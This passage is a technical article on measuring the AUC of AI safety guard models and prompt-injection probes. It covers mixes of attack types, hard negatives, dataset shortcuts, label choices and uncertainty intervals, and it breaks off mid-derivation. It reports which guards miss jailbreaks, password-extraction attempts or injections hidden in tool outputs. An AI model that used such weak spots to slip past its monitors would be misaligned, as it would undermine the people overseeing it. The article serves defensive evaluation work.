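The share of each attack type among the harmful prompts can decide which of two classifiers looks better. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested two of Meta's guard models on several kinds of attack. Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 15.2% of attempts to extract a secret password. PromptGuard 2 flagged 36.7% of the direct requests and 100% of the extraction attempts. The false-alarm rate was 3.0% for Llama Guard and 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. The formula for the AUC of a yes/no verdict gives the first two columns below, and the mixture rule gives the other two.

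| | AUC, harmful requests | AUC, password extraction | Overall AUC, 90% harmful requests | Overall AUC, 90% extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.972 | 0.561 | 0.931 | 0.602 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.682 | 0.998 | 0.713 | 0.966 |

The order of the two guards flips when direct requests make up about 60% of the harmful set, even though only the mix of attacks has changed.

### A grave category with a small share

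Suppose requests about biological weapons make up 1% of the harmful prompts. They contribute 0.01 to the AUC if the classifier ranks them all above every benign prompt, 0.005 if it ranks them at random, and nothing if it ranks them all below every benign prompt. A classifier that ranks all the other harmful prompts perfectly therefore has an AUC of at least 0.99, however it ranks the requests about biological weapons.

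In general, a category's failure costs its share times one minus its own AUC. Severity does not enter into it.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports results for 14 guard models on 43,393 harmful and 35,938 benign prompts from four public sources. All of the benign prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets from the web. Qwen Guard, the model with the highest detection rate, had an AUC of 0.689. The published AUCs match the formula for verdicts, so we can use it to work out Qwen Guard's false-alarm rate, about 46%, and then its AUC for each source of harmful prompts.

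| Source of harmful prompts | Number | Share | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 72.8% | 80.0% | 0.670 |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 26.6% | 94.8% | 0.743 |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0.4% | 54.5% | 0.542 |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.770 |

Qwen Guard missed almost half of StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests written to test whether models refuse. Catching all of them would have raised the overall AUC by less than 0.001. Qwen Guard caught 97.7% of the 173 harmful prompts about suicide and self-harm, but missing them all would have lowered the AUC by only about 0.002. However, keeping only the harmful prompts from BeaverTails would have raised the AUC to 0.743 without any improvement in the guard.

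### Easy and hard benign prompts

The same arithmetic applies to the benign prompts, where it is easier to exploit because easy benign prompts are plentiful. For example, a classifier might have an AUC of 0.99 against ordinary chat but 0.70 against hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Share of hard negatives | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.845 | 0.70 |

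A tester with 500 hard and 500 easy benign prompts gets an AUC of 0.845. Adding 4,000 easy prompts, such as requests for recipes and holiday plans, lowers the share of hard negatives from 50% to 10% and raises the AUC to 0.961.

Easy negatives also let a classifier score well by using cues other than the harmful content. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied activation probes for detecting injections during an agent's simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. In the usual test, the harmful examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the benign examples are other moments from the same attacked runs. The probes had a median AUC of 0.99 across six models. But a classifier that used no activations or words, only four numbers for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, reached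 0.96 to 0.98.

They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. The probes' median AUC fell to 0.87, and the seven-number classifier's fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. So the probes had learned something about injections, though much less than an AUC of 0.99 suggests. Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data raised the probes' AUC against twins to 0.98. The usual test could not have shown this improvement, because the old and new probes both scored almost 1.00 on it.

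How hard a benign prompt is to classify depends on the harmful prompts it is compared with. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts designed to sound alarming. Yet when Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compared them with harmful requests from a different dataset, AdvBench, probes on five models had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999. Schwarz then used language models to help write pairs of requests that share a topic and similar phrasing, with only one request in each pair asking for something harmful. On the main set of 70 pairs, the unchanged probes had AUCs of 0.701 to 0.860.

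The probes did better, ranking 82.9% to 92.9% of the pairs correctly, when Schwarz compared each harmful request only with its own partner. An AUC also compares requests across topics, and requests on some topics seem to score higher overall.

Hardness also depends on the classifier. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations. With AdvBench as the harmful set and ordinary instructions as the benign set, the AUC was 1.000 in English and 0.977 in Amharic. With XSTest, it was 0.997 in English and 0.561 in Amharic. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.688 on AdvBench and ordinary instructions, and 0.534 on XSTest.

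The benign prompts may not explain all of that drop, because Balani and Panda also changed the harmful prompts and trained a separate probe for each condition. A similar problem affects *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), where probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest but 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, another set with benign prompts that sound alarming. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, so the harmful prompts were harder to detect too. Isolating the effect of hard negatives requires keeping the classifier and the harmful prompts fixed and changing only the benign set.

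### AUCs for subgroups

An average can hide a bad combination, so a report should give the result for each combination. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed how to do this for classifiers of toxic comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They worried that such classifiers treat any mention of a frequently attacked group as toxic, so they computed three AUCs for each group.

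| | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | poor ranking within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | all others | mention the group | false alarms on the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | mention the group | all others | missed toxicity about the group |

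In all three, at least one class comes entirely from the group, so the rest of the data can't drown out its errors.

On simple template sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of Google's Perspective toxicity classifier had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It could tell toxic from non-toxic sentences containing the word, but it tended to score the non-toxic ones above toxic sentences without it. The test used 50 identity terms. If each term appeared in an equal share of the sentences, this failure would lower the overall AUC by only about 0.011. A later version, trained to reduce this bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

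These AUCs miss some differences between groups. If all the scores for one group are slightly higher, but not by enough to put any pair in the wrong order, all three AUCs stay at 1. Borkan and colleagues therefore also use the U statistic to compare toxic comments about the group with other toxic comments, and do the same for non-toxic comments. The ideal result for each comparison is 0.5.

The approach also applies to safety classifiers, with harm categories and topics in place of identity groups. For a filter that might flag harmless cybersecurity questions, the BPSN AUC compares those questions with harmful prompts on other subjects.

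David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compute what they call "shared-benign AUC" by ranking each dataset's malicious prompts against one fixed pool of benign prompts. Only four of their 13 datasets contain both classes, but nine contain malicious prompts, so the shared pool gives them nine comparable AUCs instead of four. They test whether a short instruction added after the user's message helps a probe. One instruction, to read the message carefully, lowered the average AUC on Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.44 points out of 100. They report results per dataset because the same instruction helped on two datasets but cut the AUC on Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, from 83 to 63.

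An AUC computed on a shared benign pool still averages over types of benign prompt, so it is worth adding an AUC for each important type of hard negative. Prompts that differ slightly in wording can also be treated as separate groups. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) computes one AUC for a component's original requests and another for reworded versions, each against items of the other class. It separately counts the harmful prompts caught beyond those the model would refuse anyway.

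### Leaving out whole datasets

People who train their own classifier usually split each dataset into training and test parts. This can inflate the AUC a great deal, as Fomin's measurements show.

The study combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, password extraction, and injections hidden in emails, code and tool outputs. The benign ones include Enron's corporate emails and several collections of ordinary instructions. The main classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's internal state at the end of the user's message.

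Fomin evaluated it in two ways. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so prompts from every dataset appear on both sides. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each. (Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this, which left 17 rounds.)

| Model supplying the internal states | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
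|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama, the classifier misranks an estimated 1 pair in 250 in cross-validation, but about 1 in 11 on unfamiliar datasets. Some of the datasets come with official test sets, on which the AUC was 0.997, but these don't measure performance on unfamiliar data because their prompts have the same origin as the training prompts.

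The gaps differ widely between datasets. Six have official test sets, and for these Fomin compared accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Accuracy, official test set | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (injections and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
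| Enron (benign emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (injections and benign prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections and benign prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of it, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so small gaps between them are imprecise. Results also vary by model. When InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

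The pooled AUC of 0.912 combines scores from every round, and each round trains a new classifier. Most of its pairs therefore compare a harmful prompt scored by one classifier with a benign prompt scored by another, and the two classifiers may not use the same scale. The best threshold for a dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Some of the 8.4 points could come from this mismatch rather than from worse ranking. But each dataset that contains both classes also has its own AUC, computed from a single classifier's scores, and these ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard down to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables. Ranking is therefore clearly poor on at least some unfamiliar datasets.

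The mixture rule also applies here. BIPIA supplies about 29% of the malicious prompts. HarmBench, where the Llama probe caught only 42.8% of harmful requests, supplies less than 1%, so it can hardly affect the pooled AUC.

### Dataset shortcuts

A classifier may do so much worse on a new dataset because it has learned to recognise its training datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so a classifier that recognises Enron's email formatting can mark those prompts benign without having learned to detect attacks. Recognising datasets is easy. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

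To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many features that ideally each respond to one recognisable pattern. Fomin took the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, then retrained the classifier with each dataset left out in turn. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it kept less than half of its original weight in any round, and 14 of the 50 (28%) met this criterion.

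Eight of the 14 were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so a simple check would have passed them as genuine signs of an attack. One kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out. The 28% share of shortcuts depends on the cutoff. Requiring a feature to keep 30% of its weight lowers the share to 14%, and requiring 70% raises it to 56%. On Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44% with the original cutoff.

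Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap either. Among five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average when the dataset was left out. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets and training the classifier to ignore a prompt's origin. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75.

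Leaving out one dataset can still be too lenient a test if a similar one remains in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when one dataset was left out at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset, so some benign prompts treated as unseen were also in the training data.

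### Labels and training data

The AUC compares pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, so it depends on how the prompts are labelled. Harsh and colleagues labelled RealToxicityPrompts with an automatic toxicity score, counting anything above 0.5 as harmful, and also tried other cutoffs. Their published detection rates and precisions imply that Qwen Guard's AUC would be about 0.73 with a cutoff of 0.3 and about 0.67 with a cutoff of 0.7, even though its verdicts are the same in both cases.

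The toxicity score averages one value for the prompt and one for its continuation, but the guards scored only the prompts. A mild prompt with a highly toxic continuation could therefore count as a miss, even though the guard's input didn't include the continuation. A report should say whether its labels describe prompts or outputs, even when it is obvious which of them the classifier scored.

The labels of some borderline cases depend on how the harmful class is defined. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. A note asking people to bring their laptops to a workshop is an instruction, but to humans, so they label it benign. Their standard probes flagged a median of 90% of such notes. Those flags would be correct under a looser rule that counted every embedded instruction as an injection.

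Testers of ready-made guards often don't know what was in the training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the guard may have seen the public prompts in training, but says this is unproven. The new prompts also differ in style, because they present harmful requests as business or research questions.

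Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison, because at least 500 of the public prompts were benign and only 10 of the new ones were. Llama-Guard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, yet Young's other figures imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from the smaller share of benign prompts, which the model almost always lets through. By the same calculation, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard caught fell from about 90% to about a third, so it does perform worse on the new ones. The change in the share of benign prompts would not in itself have affected an AUC.

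### What to record

Readers of an AUC need to know how the tester chose the harmful and benign prompts. The entries below are for an imaginary test of a prompt filter.

| Choice | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Source of each class | Harmful: HarmBench and 200 prompts from our own red team. Benign: one week of user chats, and XSTest's safe prompts. |
| Shares of harm categories | Cybercrime 50%, fraud 30%, weapons 19%, self-harm 1%. |
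| Share of hard negatives | 250 of 1,250 benign prompts (20%), all from XSTest. |
| Labelling rule | Harmful if a full answer would give practical help with a crime or self-injury. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, which can matter a lot in a small test set. |
| Overlap with training data | No training prompts from HarmBench or XSTest. We removed near-duplicates of the rest. |
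| What the labels describe | The prompt alone, before any answer. |

If this record includes a table of AUCs for each combination of harm category and benign type, readers can apply their own weights. For the classifier with an AUC of 0.99 against ordinary chat and 0.70 against hard negatives, an operator whose benign traffic is 2% hard negatives would expect an AUC of about 0.984. An operator serving security researchers, where the share might be 60%, would expect 0.816. Both estimates assume that the prompts within each type resemble those in the test, which the operator can check only by labelling some real traffic.

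## Measuring the uncertainty when harmful examples are few

An AUC comes from one sample of harmful and benign items, and another sample chosen by the same rules would give a somewhat different value. This is easy to forget when there are many pairs. A test with 42 harmful and 1,092 benign items has 45,864 pairs, yet two or three badly scored harmful items can account for most of the misranked pairs.

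*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs based on roughly those numbers. Its test is a good example because clinicians provided the labels and harmful examples are realistically rare.

### The MindGuard results

MindGuard is a pair of classifiers that check messages to a mental-health chatbot for signs that users may harm themselves or someone else. To test them, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot. Three other psychologists labelled each user message, or turn, and each turn received the label most of them chose. The test set has 1,134 turns from 67 conversations. About 42 of the turns (3.7%) are unsafe, and they come from about 17 of the conversations (25.4%).

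| Classifier | AUC | False-alarm rate at 90% detection | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

The AUC gap between MindGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B is 0.012, or about 550 pairs. Each harmful turn belongs to 1,092 pairs, one for each benign turn. If one harmful turn drops past half of the benign turns, the classifier loses 546 pairs, almost the whole gap. If one harmful turn moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC falls by 1/42, or 0.024, twice the gap.

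The false-alarm rates also depend on individual turns. Detecting 90% of 42 harmful turns means catching 38, and detecting 95% means catching 40, so only two turns separate the last two columns.

The published tables give no standard errors. The standard errors and intervals for MindGuard below are our own arithmetic from the paper's rounded figures.

### The Hanley–McNeil variance

If one harmful item has an unusually low score, it loses to many benign items at once. Pairs that share an item therefore tend to be right or wrong together, and they carry less information than the same number of separate pairs. The variance formula that Hanley and McNeil give accounts for this. With $m$ harmful items, $n$ benign items and an AUC of $A$,

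$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}.$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random harmful items both outscore one random benign item. $Q_2$ is the chance that one random harmful item outscores two random benign items. If no pairs shared an item, only the $A(1-A)$ term would remain. The $Q_1$ term comes from pairs that share a benign item, and the $Q_2$ term from pairs that share a harmful one.

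As $n$ grows without limit, the variance approaches $(Q_2-A^2)/m$. So once benign items are plentiful, adding more barely reduces the variance, and the precision depends mainly on the number of harmful items, $m$.

We can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the scores. If we have only the AUC, Hanley and McNeil suggest $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$, which hold when both sets of scores follow exponential distributions. For MindGuard 8B:

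1. $A^2=0.9643$, $Q_1=0.9646$ and $Q_2=0.9731$.
2. The three terms in the numerator are 0.018, 0.013 and 9.555. Nearly all of the variance comes from pairs that share a harmful turn.
3. Dividing the total by 45,864 gives a variance of 0.000209 and a standard error of 0.0145.

Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.0006. By the formula, these 45,864 pairs carry only about as much information as 85 independent ones. Hanley and McNeil similarly found that the 2,958 pairs from their CT images were about as informative as 100 separate pairs.

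The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 0.954 to 1.010, although an AUC can't exceed 1.

The estimated standard error also depends on the assumption that scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that different distributions gave similar standard errors in the cases they plotted, but this no longer holds when the AUC is this high and the classes are this unequal. The table compares their approximation with the standard error for two normal distributions with equal variance, at an AUC of 0.982.

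| Harmful turns | Benign turns | Standard error, exponential | Standard error, bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 0.0149 | 0.0114 |
| 42 | 1,092 | 0.0145 | 0.0080 |
| 42 | unlimited | 0.0144 | 0.0079 |
| 168 | 1,092 | 0.0072 | 0.0042 |

The two columns give different error sizes, but in both, quadrupling the number of harmful turns cuts the error about in half, while adding unlimited benign turns barely reduces it.

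### DeLong's method and placement values

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published a method in 1988 that uses the actual scores and makes no assumption about their distribution. We can describe it with *placement values*. The placement value of a harmful item is the share of benign items that score above it, with ties counted as half. An item that outscores every benign item has a placement value of 0, and one that scores below them all has a placement value of 1. The AUC is one minus the average placement value. (Placement values also limit how many harmful items a threshold can miss at a given false-alarm rate.)

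Each benign item has a matching value, which is the share of harmful items that score below it. The average of these values is also one minus the AUC. Schalk et al. (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, write DeLong's variance as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(A)=\frac{s_h^2}{m}+\frac{s_b^2}{n},$$

where $s_h^2$ is the sample variance of the harmful items' values and $s_b^2$ that of the benign items' values.

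Take the three harmful prompts that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the four benign ones that scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

1. The harmful prompts have placement values of 0, 1/4 and 1/4. Their average is 1/6, so the AUC is 5/6, and their variance is 1/48.
2. Two of the three harmful prompts score below the benign prompt at 0.8, so its value is 2/3. The other benign prompts have values of 0. The variance is 1/9.
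3. The variance of the AUC is $\frac{1/48}{3}+\frac{1/9}{4}=\frac{5}{144}$, and the standard error is 0.19.

With seven prompts, an AUC of 0.83 is compatible with almost anything from chance to perfection.

MindGuard's 42 placement values must add up to $42\times 0.018$, or about 0.76. If all 42 were equal, the harmful turns would contribute nothing to DeLong's variance. If one harmful turn scored below 76% of the benign turns and the other 41 were perfectly ranked, the harmful turns would contribute a standard error of 0.018. The published false-alarm rates rule out both extremes, because they approximately fix the placement values of the 38th and 40th turns. With the benign turns' contribution included, the standard error must be between about 0.004 and 0.015. The Hanley–McNeil figure of 0.0145 is near the top of that range, so it may well overstate the uncertainty. Farinhas and colleagues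 released the models and the annotated conversations, so anyone can compute DeLong's standard error directly.

### Labels near the boundary

Neither formula accounts for wrong labels. The three psychologists all agreed on 94.4% of the turns, but they disagreed on about 64, more than the 42 labelled unsafe. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.57. Farinhas and colleagues attribute the contrast between the high percentage agreement and the lower alpha to the imbalance between the classes. Annotators who mark nearly everything safe will agree most of the time, even if they often disagree about which turns are unsafe.

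The paper doesn't report how many of the unsafe labels rest on a two-to-one vote. If one such turn accounted for most of MindGuard's errors, relabelling it as safe would raise the AUC to almost 1. Recomputing the AUC on unanimous turns only, and again with each disputed turn given the other label, would show how much the result depends on these votes.

### Comparing classifiers on the same items

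People often compare two AUCs by checking whether their intervals overlap. This wastes information when both classifiers scored the same items. An ambiguous message is likely to be hard for both of them, so their AUCs tend to rise and fall together from one test set to another. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_1-A_2)=\mathrm{Var}(A_1)+\mathrm{Var}(A_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_1,A_2).$$

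The Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a standard error of 0.023 for the difference in AUC between MindGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B if we ignore the covariance, and 0.011 if the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8.

Accounting for the correlation between two AUCs can greatly reduce the number of patients a study needs. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, plan a study comparing two methods of analysing blood flow in the heart muscle to diagnose a poor blood supply, with expected AUCs of 0.80 and 0.92. They want an 80% chance that the lower end of the interval for the difference in AUC is above 0.05. With a correlation of 0.8, the study needs 127 patients, but it needs 434 if the calculation ignores the correlation.

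DeLong's paired test estimates the covariance from the data. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, the test divides the difference between the AUCs by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. We can subtract one classifier's placement value from the other's for each item, then apply the variance formula to these differences. We can also use the bootstrap, which resamples the items and recomputes both AUCs on each new sample. *pROC* describes a package for the statistical language R that does this 2,000 times by default.

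Whether MindGuard's lead of 0.012 is convincing depends on how it is spread over the 42 harmful turns. The item-by-item differences add up to about 0.5. If one turn accounts for all of that, the standard error of the lead is also 0.012, and the result is well within the range of chance. If four turns contribute equally and no turn gets worse, the lead is about two standard errors, just enough for the usual 5% level before counting any variation from the benign turns. We can't tell from the published AUCs which case is closer to the truth. But the lead of 0.242 over Llama Guard 3 1B is too large for a few turns to explain.

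Testing the two classifiers on separate samples would take much more data. Hanley and McNeil's sample-size formula gives about 1,200 harmful and 1,200 benign turns per classifier for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.970 and 0.982 with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The paired test compares two finished classifiers. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* stresses that DeLong's method treats the models as fixed and counts only the variation from drawing new test items. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same training method would win again with different training data. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, simulated this with logistic regression on 100 input variables, using 800 training items and 200 test items. DeLong's 95% interval contained the fitted model's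 AUC 94.6% of the time, but contained the AUC that the model would have had with the true coefficients only 68.4% of the time.

### Resampling whole conversations

So far we have treated the turns as independent, but they come from conversations that average 17 turns each. The classifier scores each turn using the whole conversation up to that point. If it misinterprets a patient's indirect way of speaking, it may score several turns in a row incorrectly. The 42 harmful turns come from about 17 conversations, so there may be far fewer than 42 independent chances to fail.

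*Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* notes that the Hanley–McNeil and DeLong methods are appropriate only for independent observations. If the harmful turns were spread evenly over the 17 conversations and those within a conversation always succeeded or failed together, the effective number of harmful turns would be 17, and the Hanley–McNeil standard error would rise from 0.0145 to about 0.023. The actual increase is probably smaller, but we can't calculate it without the scores.

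The *cluster bootstrap* estimates it directly:

1. Draw 67 conversations at random with replacement, keeping all the turns of each one. Some conversations will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Compute both classifiers' AUCs on this new collection, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) applies the same procedure to X-ray images, resampling patients instead of conversations. Resampling single images would break up each patient's set and hide the resemblance among its images. Instead of resampling, one can use Nancy Obuchowski's extension of DeLong's method to clustered data, a formula that adds up the placement values within each cluster before calculating the variance.

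We have to decide what counts as a cluster. Ten psychologists wrote all of MindGuard's test conversations, based on seven patient types, so conversations that share a writer or a patient type may also be alike. In a separate test, Farinhas and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 145 scripted attacks, running each script five times. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, adding MindGuard 4B cut the share of runs in which the system failed to respond to the crisis from 25.1% to 7.6%. An interval for that improvement should resample the 145 scripts rather than the 725 runs.

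Safety datasets often contain groups of similar examples, such as rewordings of one request, translations of one prompt, or attempts by one red-teamer. We may learn little more from testing on 500 harmful prompts made by rewording 25 requests than from testing on the 25 requests alone.

### Intervals when the AUC is close to 1

The usual symmetric interval works worst when the AUC is close to 1, as it is for good classifiers. Estimates can't go above 1 but can fall well below it, so their distribution is skewed. Hanley and McNeil advise against a symmetric interval when the equivalent number of independent pairs times the error rate is below 5. For MindGuard, this product is about $85\times 0.018$, or 1.5.

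The problem is clearest when the observed AUC is exactly 1. All the placement values are then 0, so DeLong's variance is 0 and the interval runs from 1 to 1. The Hanley–McNeil formula also gives a variance of 0. The bootstrap produces the same interval, because every harmful item still outscores every benign one in every resample. The interval is the same whether there are 10 harmful items or 10,000. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, warn that such single-point intervals hide the uncertainty about unseen data.

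Adding a hypothetical harmful item at the bottom of the ranking shows this uncertainty. With 42 perfectly ranked harmful items, the addition would lower the AUC from 1 to $42/43$, or 0.977. An exact bound on the miss rate at a fixed threshold also works with few harmful items, because it depends on the number tested.

When the AUC is high but below 1, the *logit interval* is usually better than the plain one. It converts the AUC to log-odds, builds a symmetric interval there, and converts the ends back:

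$$\log\frac{A}{1-A}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{A(1-A)}.$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. For MindGuard 8B, the log-odds are 4.00 and the margin is 1.60, which gives an interval from 0.917 to 0.996. Using the smaller standard error for bell curves, it is 0.957 to 0.993. Either way, the interval includes Llama Guard's 0.970. (At an AUC of exactly 1, the log-odds are infinite and the method fails.)

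Statisticians test such methods by simulating many datasets with a known AUC and counting how often the interval contains it. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. In the table, the figures for 20 or 200 items at an AUC of 0.92 come from Kampf and colleagues, and the rest come from Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*. Kampf and colleagues proved that DeLong's interval and the Mann–Whitney interval are the same, so the table lists their results together.

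| Interval | True AUC | Test set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong, plain | 0.92 | 10 positive, 10 negative | 79% |
| DeLong, plain | 0.90 | 20 positive, 20 negative | 89% |
| DeLong, plain | 0.92 | 100 positive, 100 negative | 94% |
| DeLong, logit | 0.7–0.9 | 100 or 200 items, half positive | about 95% |
| DeLong, logit | 0.7–0.9 | 40 to 200 items, one in ten positive | slightly below 95% |
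| Modified Wald | 0.7–0.9 | 40 to 200 items, one in ten positive | 76% (median) |

The modified Wald interval is popular because it needs only the AUC and the total number of items. It fails on unbalanced data for the same reason, treating 42 harmful and 1,092 benign turns as if there were 567 of each. Other simple intervals that use only the total, such as Wilson's, have the same flaw. At an observed AUC of 1, Wilson's interval for 1,134 turns would run from 0.997 to 1, which is far too narrow for a test with 42 harmful turns.

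Shu and Zou also found coverage close to 95% for the logit interval, even with 63 items in total. But these studies tested AUCs only up to about 0.92, and none had MindGuard's ratio of 26 benign turns per harmful one. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) found that a standard variance estimate became unreliable when a high AUC, a small sample and many rating categories occurred together. Kottas and colleagues also found that the logit interval's coverage fell when positive and negative scores had different spreads, to a median of 89% in one case. For an AUC of 0.98 with a few dozen harmful items, the logit interval is a sensible default, but its 95% coverage is approximate.

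The bootstrap is no more reliable when there are few harmful items. In *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, Tasche (2009) simulated credit scores for 5 to 50 defaulting borrowers and 250 others, with an AUC of about 0.72. With 20 or fewer defaulters, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Plain normal intervals did better but still covered the true AUC less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap does poorly partly because a small group can be resampled in only a few ways, just 126 for five items.

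The type of bootstrap may also have contributed. Tasche used the "basic" version, which reflects the resampled values around the original estimate. André and colleagues tested intervals on data modelled on real medical-imaging tasks and found that the basic version was nearly always the least reliable of three. The percentile version, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled values, was the most reliable overall. Step 3 of the cluster bootstrap above uses the percentile version, but MindGuard's 17 conversations with harmful turns are still in the range where Tasche found problems.

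## What the AUC implies about detection at a low false-alarm rate

Even if we knew a classifier's AUC exactly, we wouldn't know how many harmful items it would catch. If the AUC is 0.99 and the operator can tolerate false alarms on 1% of benign items, the detection rate could be anything from zero to nearly 100%. A higher AUC narrows that range by an amount we can calculate.

### A guarantee from placement values

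We again use the harmful items' placement values (the shares of benign items that score above them), which average one minus the AUC. *The Analysis of Placement Values for Evaluating Discriminatory Measures* (Pepe and Cai, 2004) shows that the ROC curve is the cumulative distribution function of these values. The detection rate at a false-alarm rate of $a$ is therefore the share of harmful items whose placement value is at most $a$. If the average is small, only a limited share of the values can be large. This is Markov's inequality, which we apply here in four steps.

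1. Choose a threshold that flags a share $a$ of the benign items.
2. A missed harmful item scores below the threshold, so every flagged benign item scores above it. Its placement value is therefore at least $a$.
3. If the miss rate is $M$, the missed items add at least $Ma$ to the average placement value. The other harmful items can't subtract anything, because no placement value is negative.
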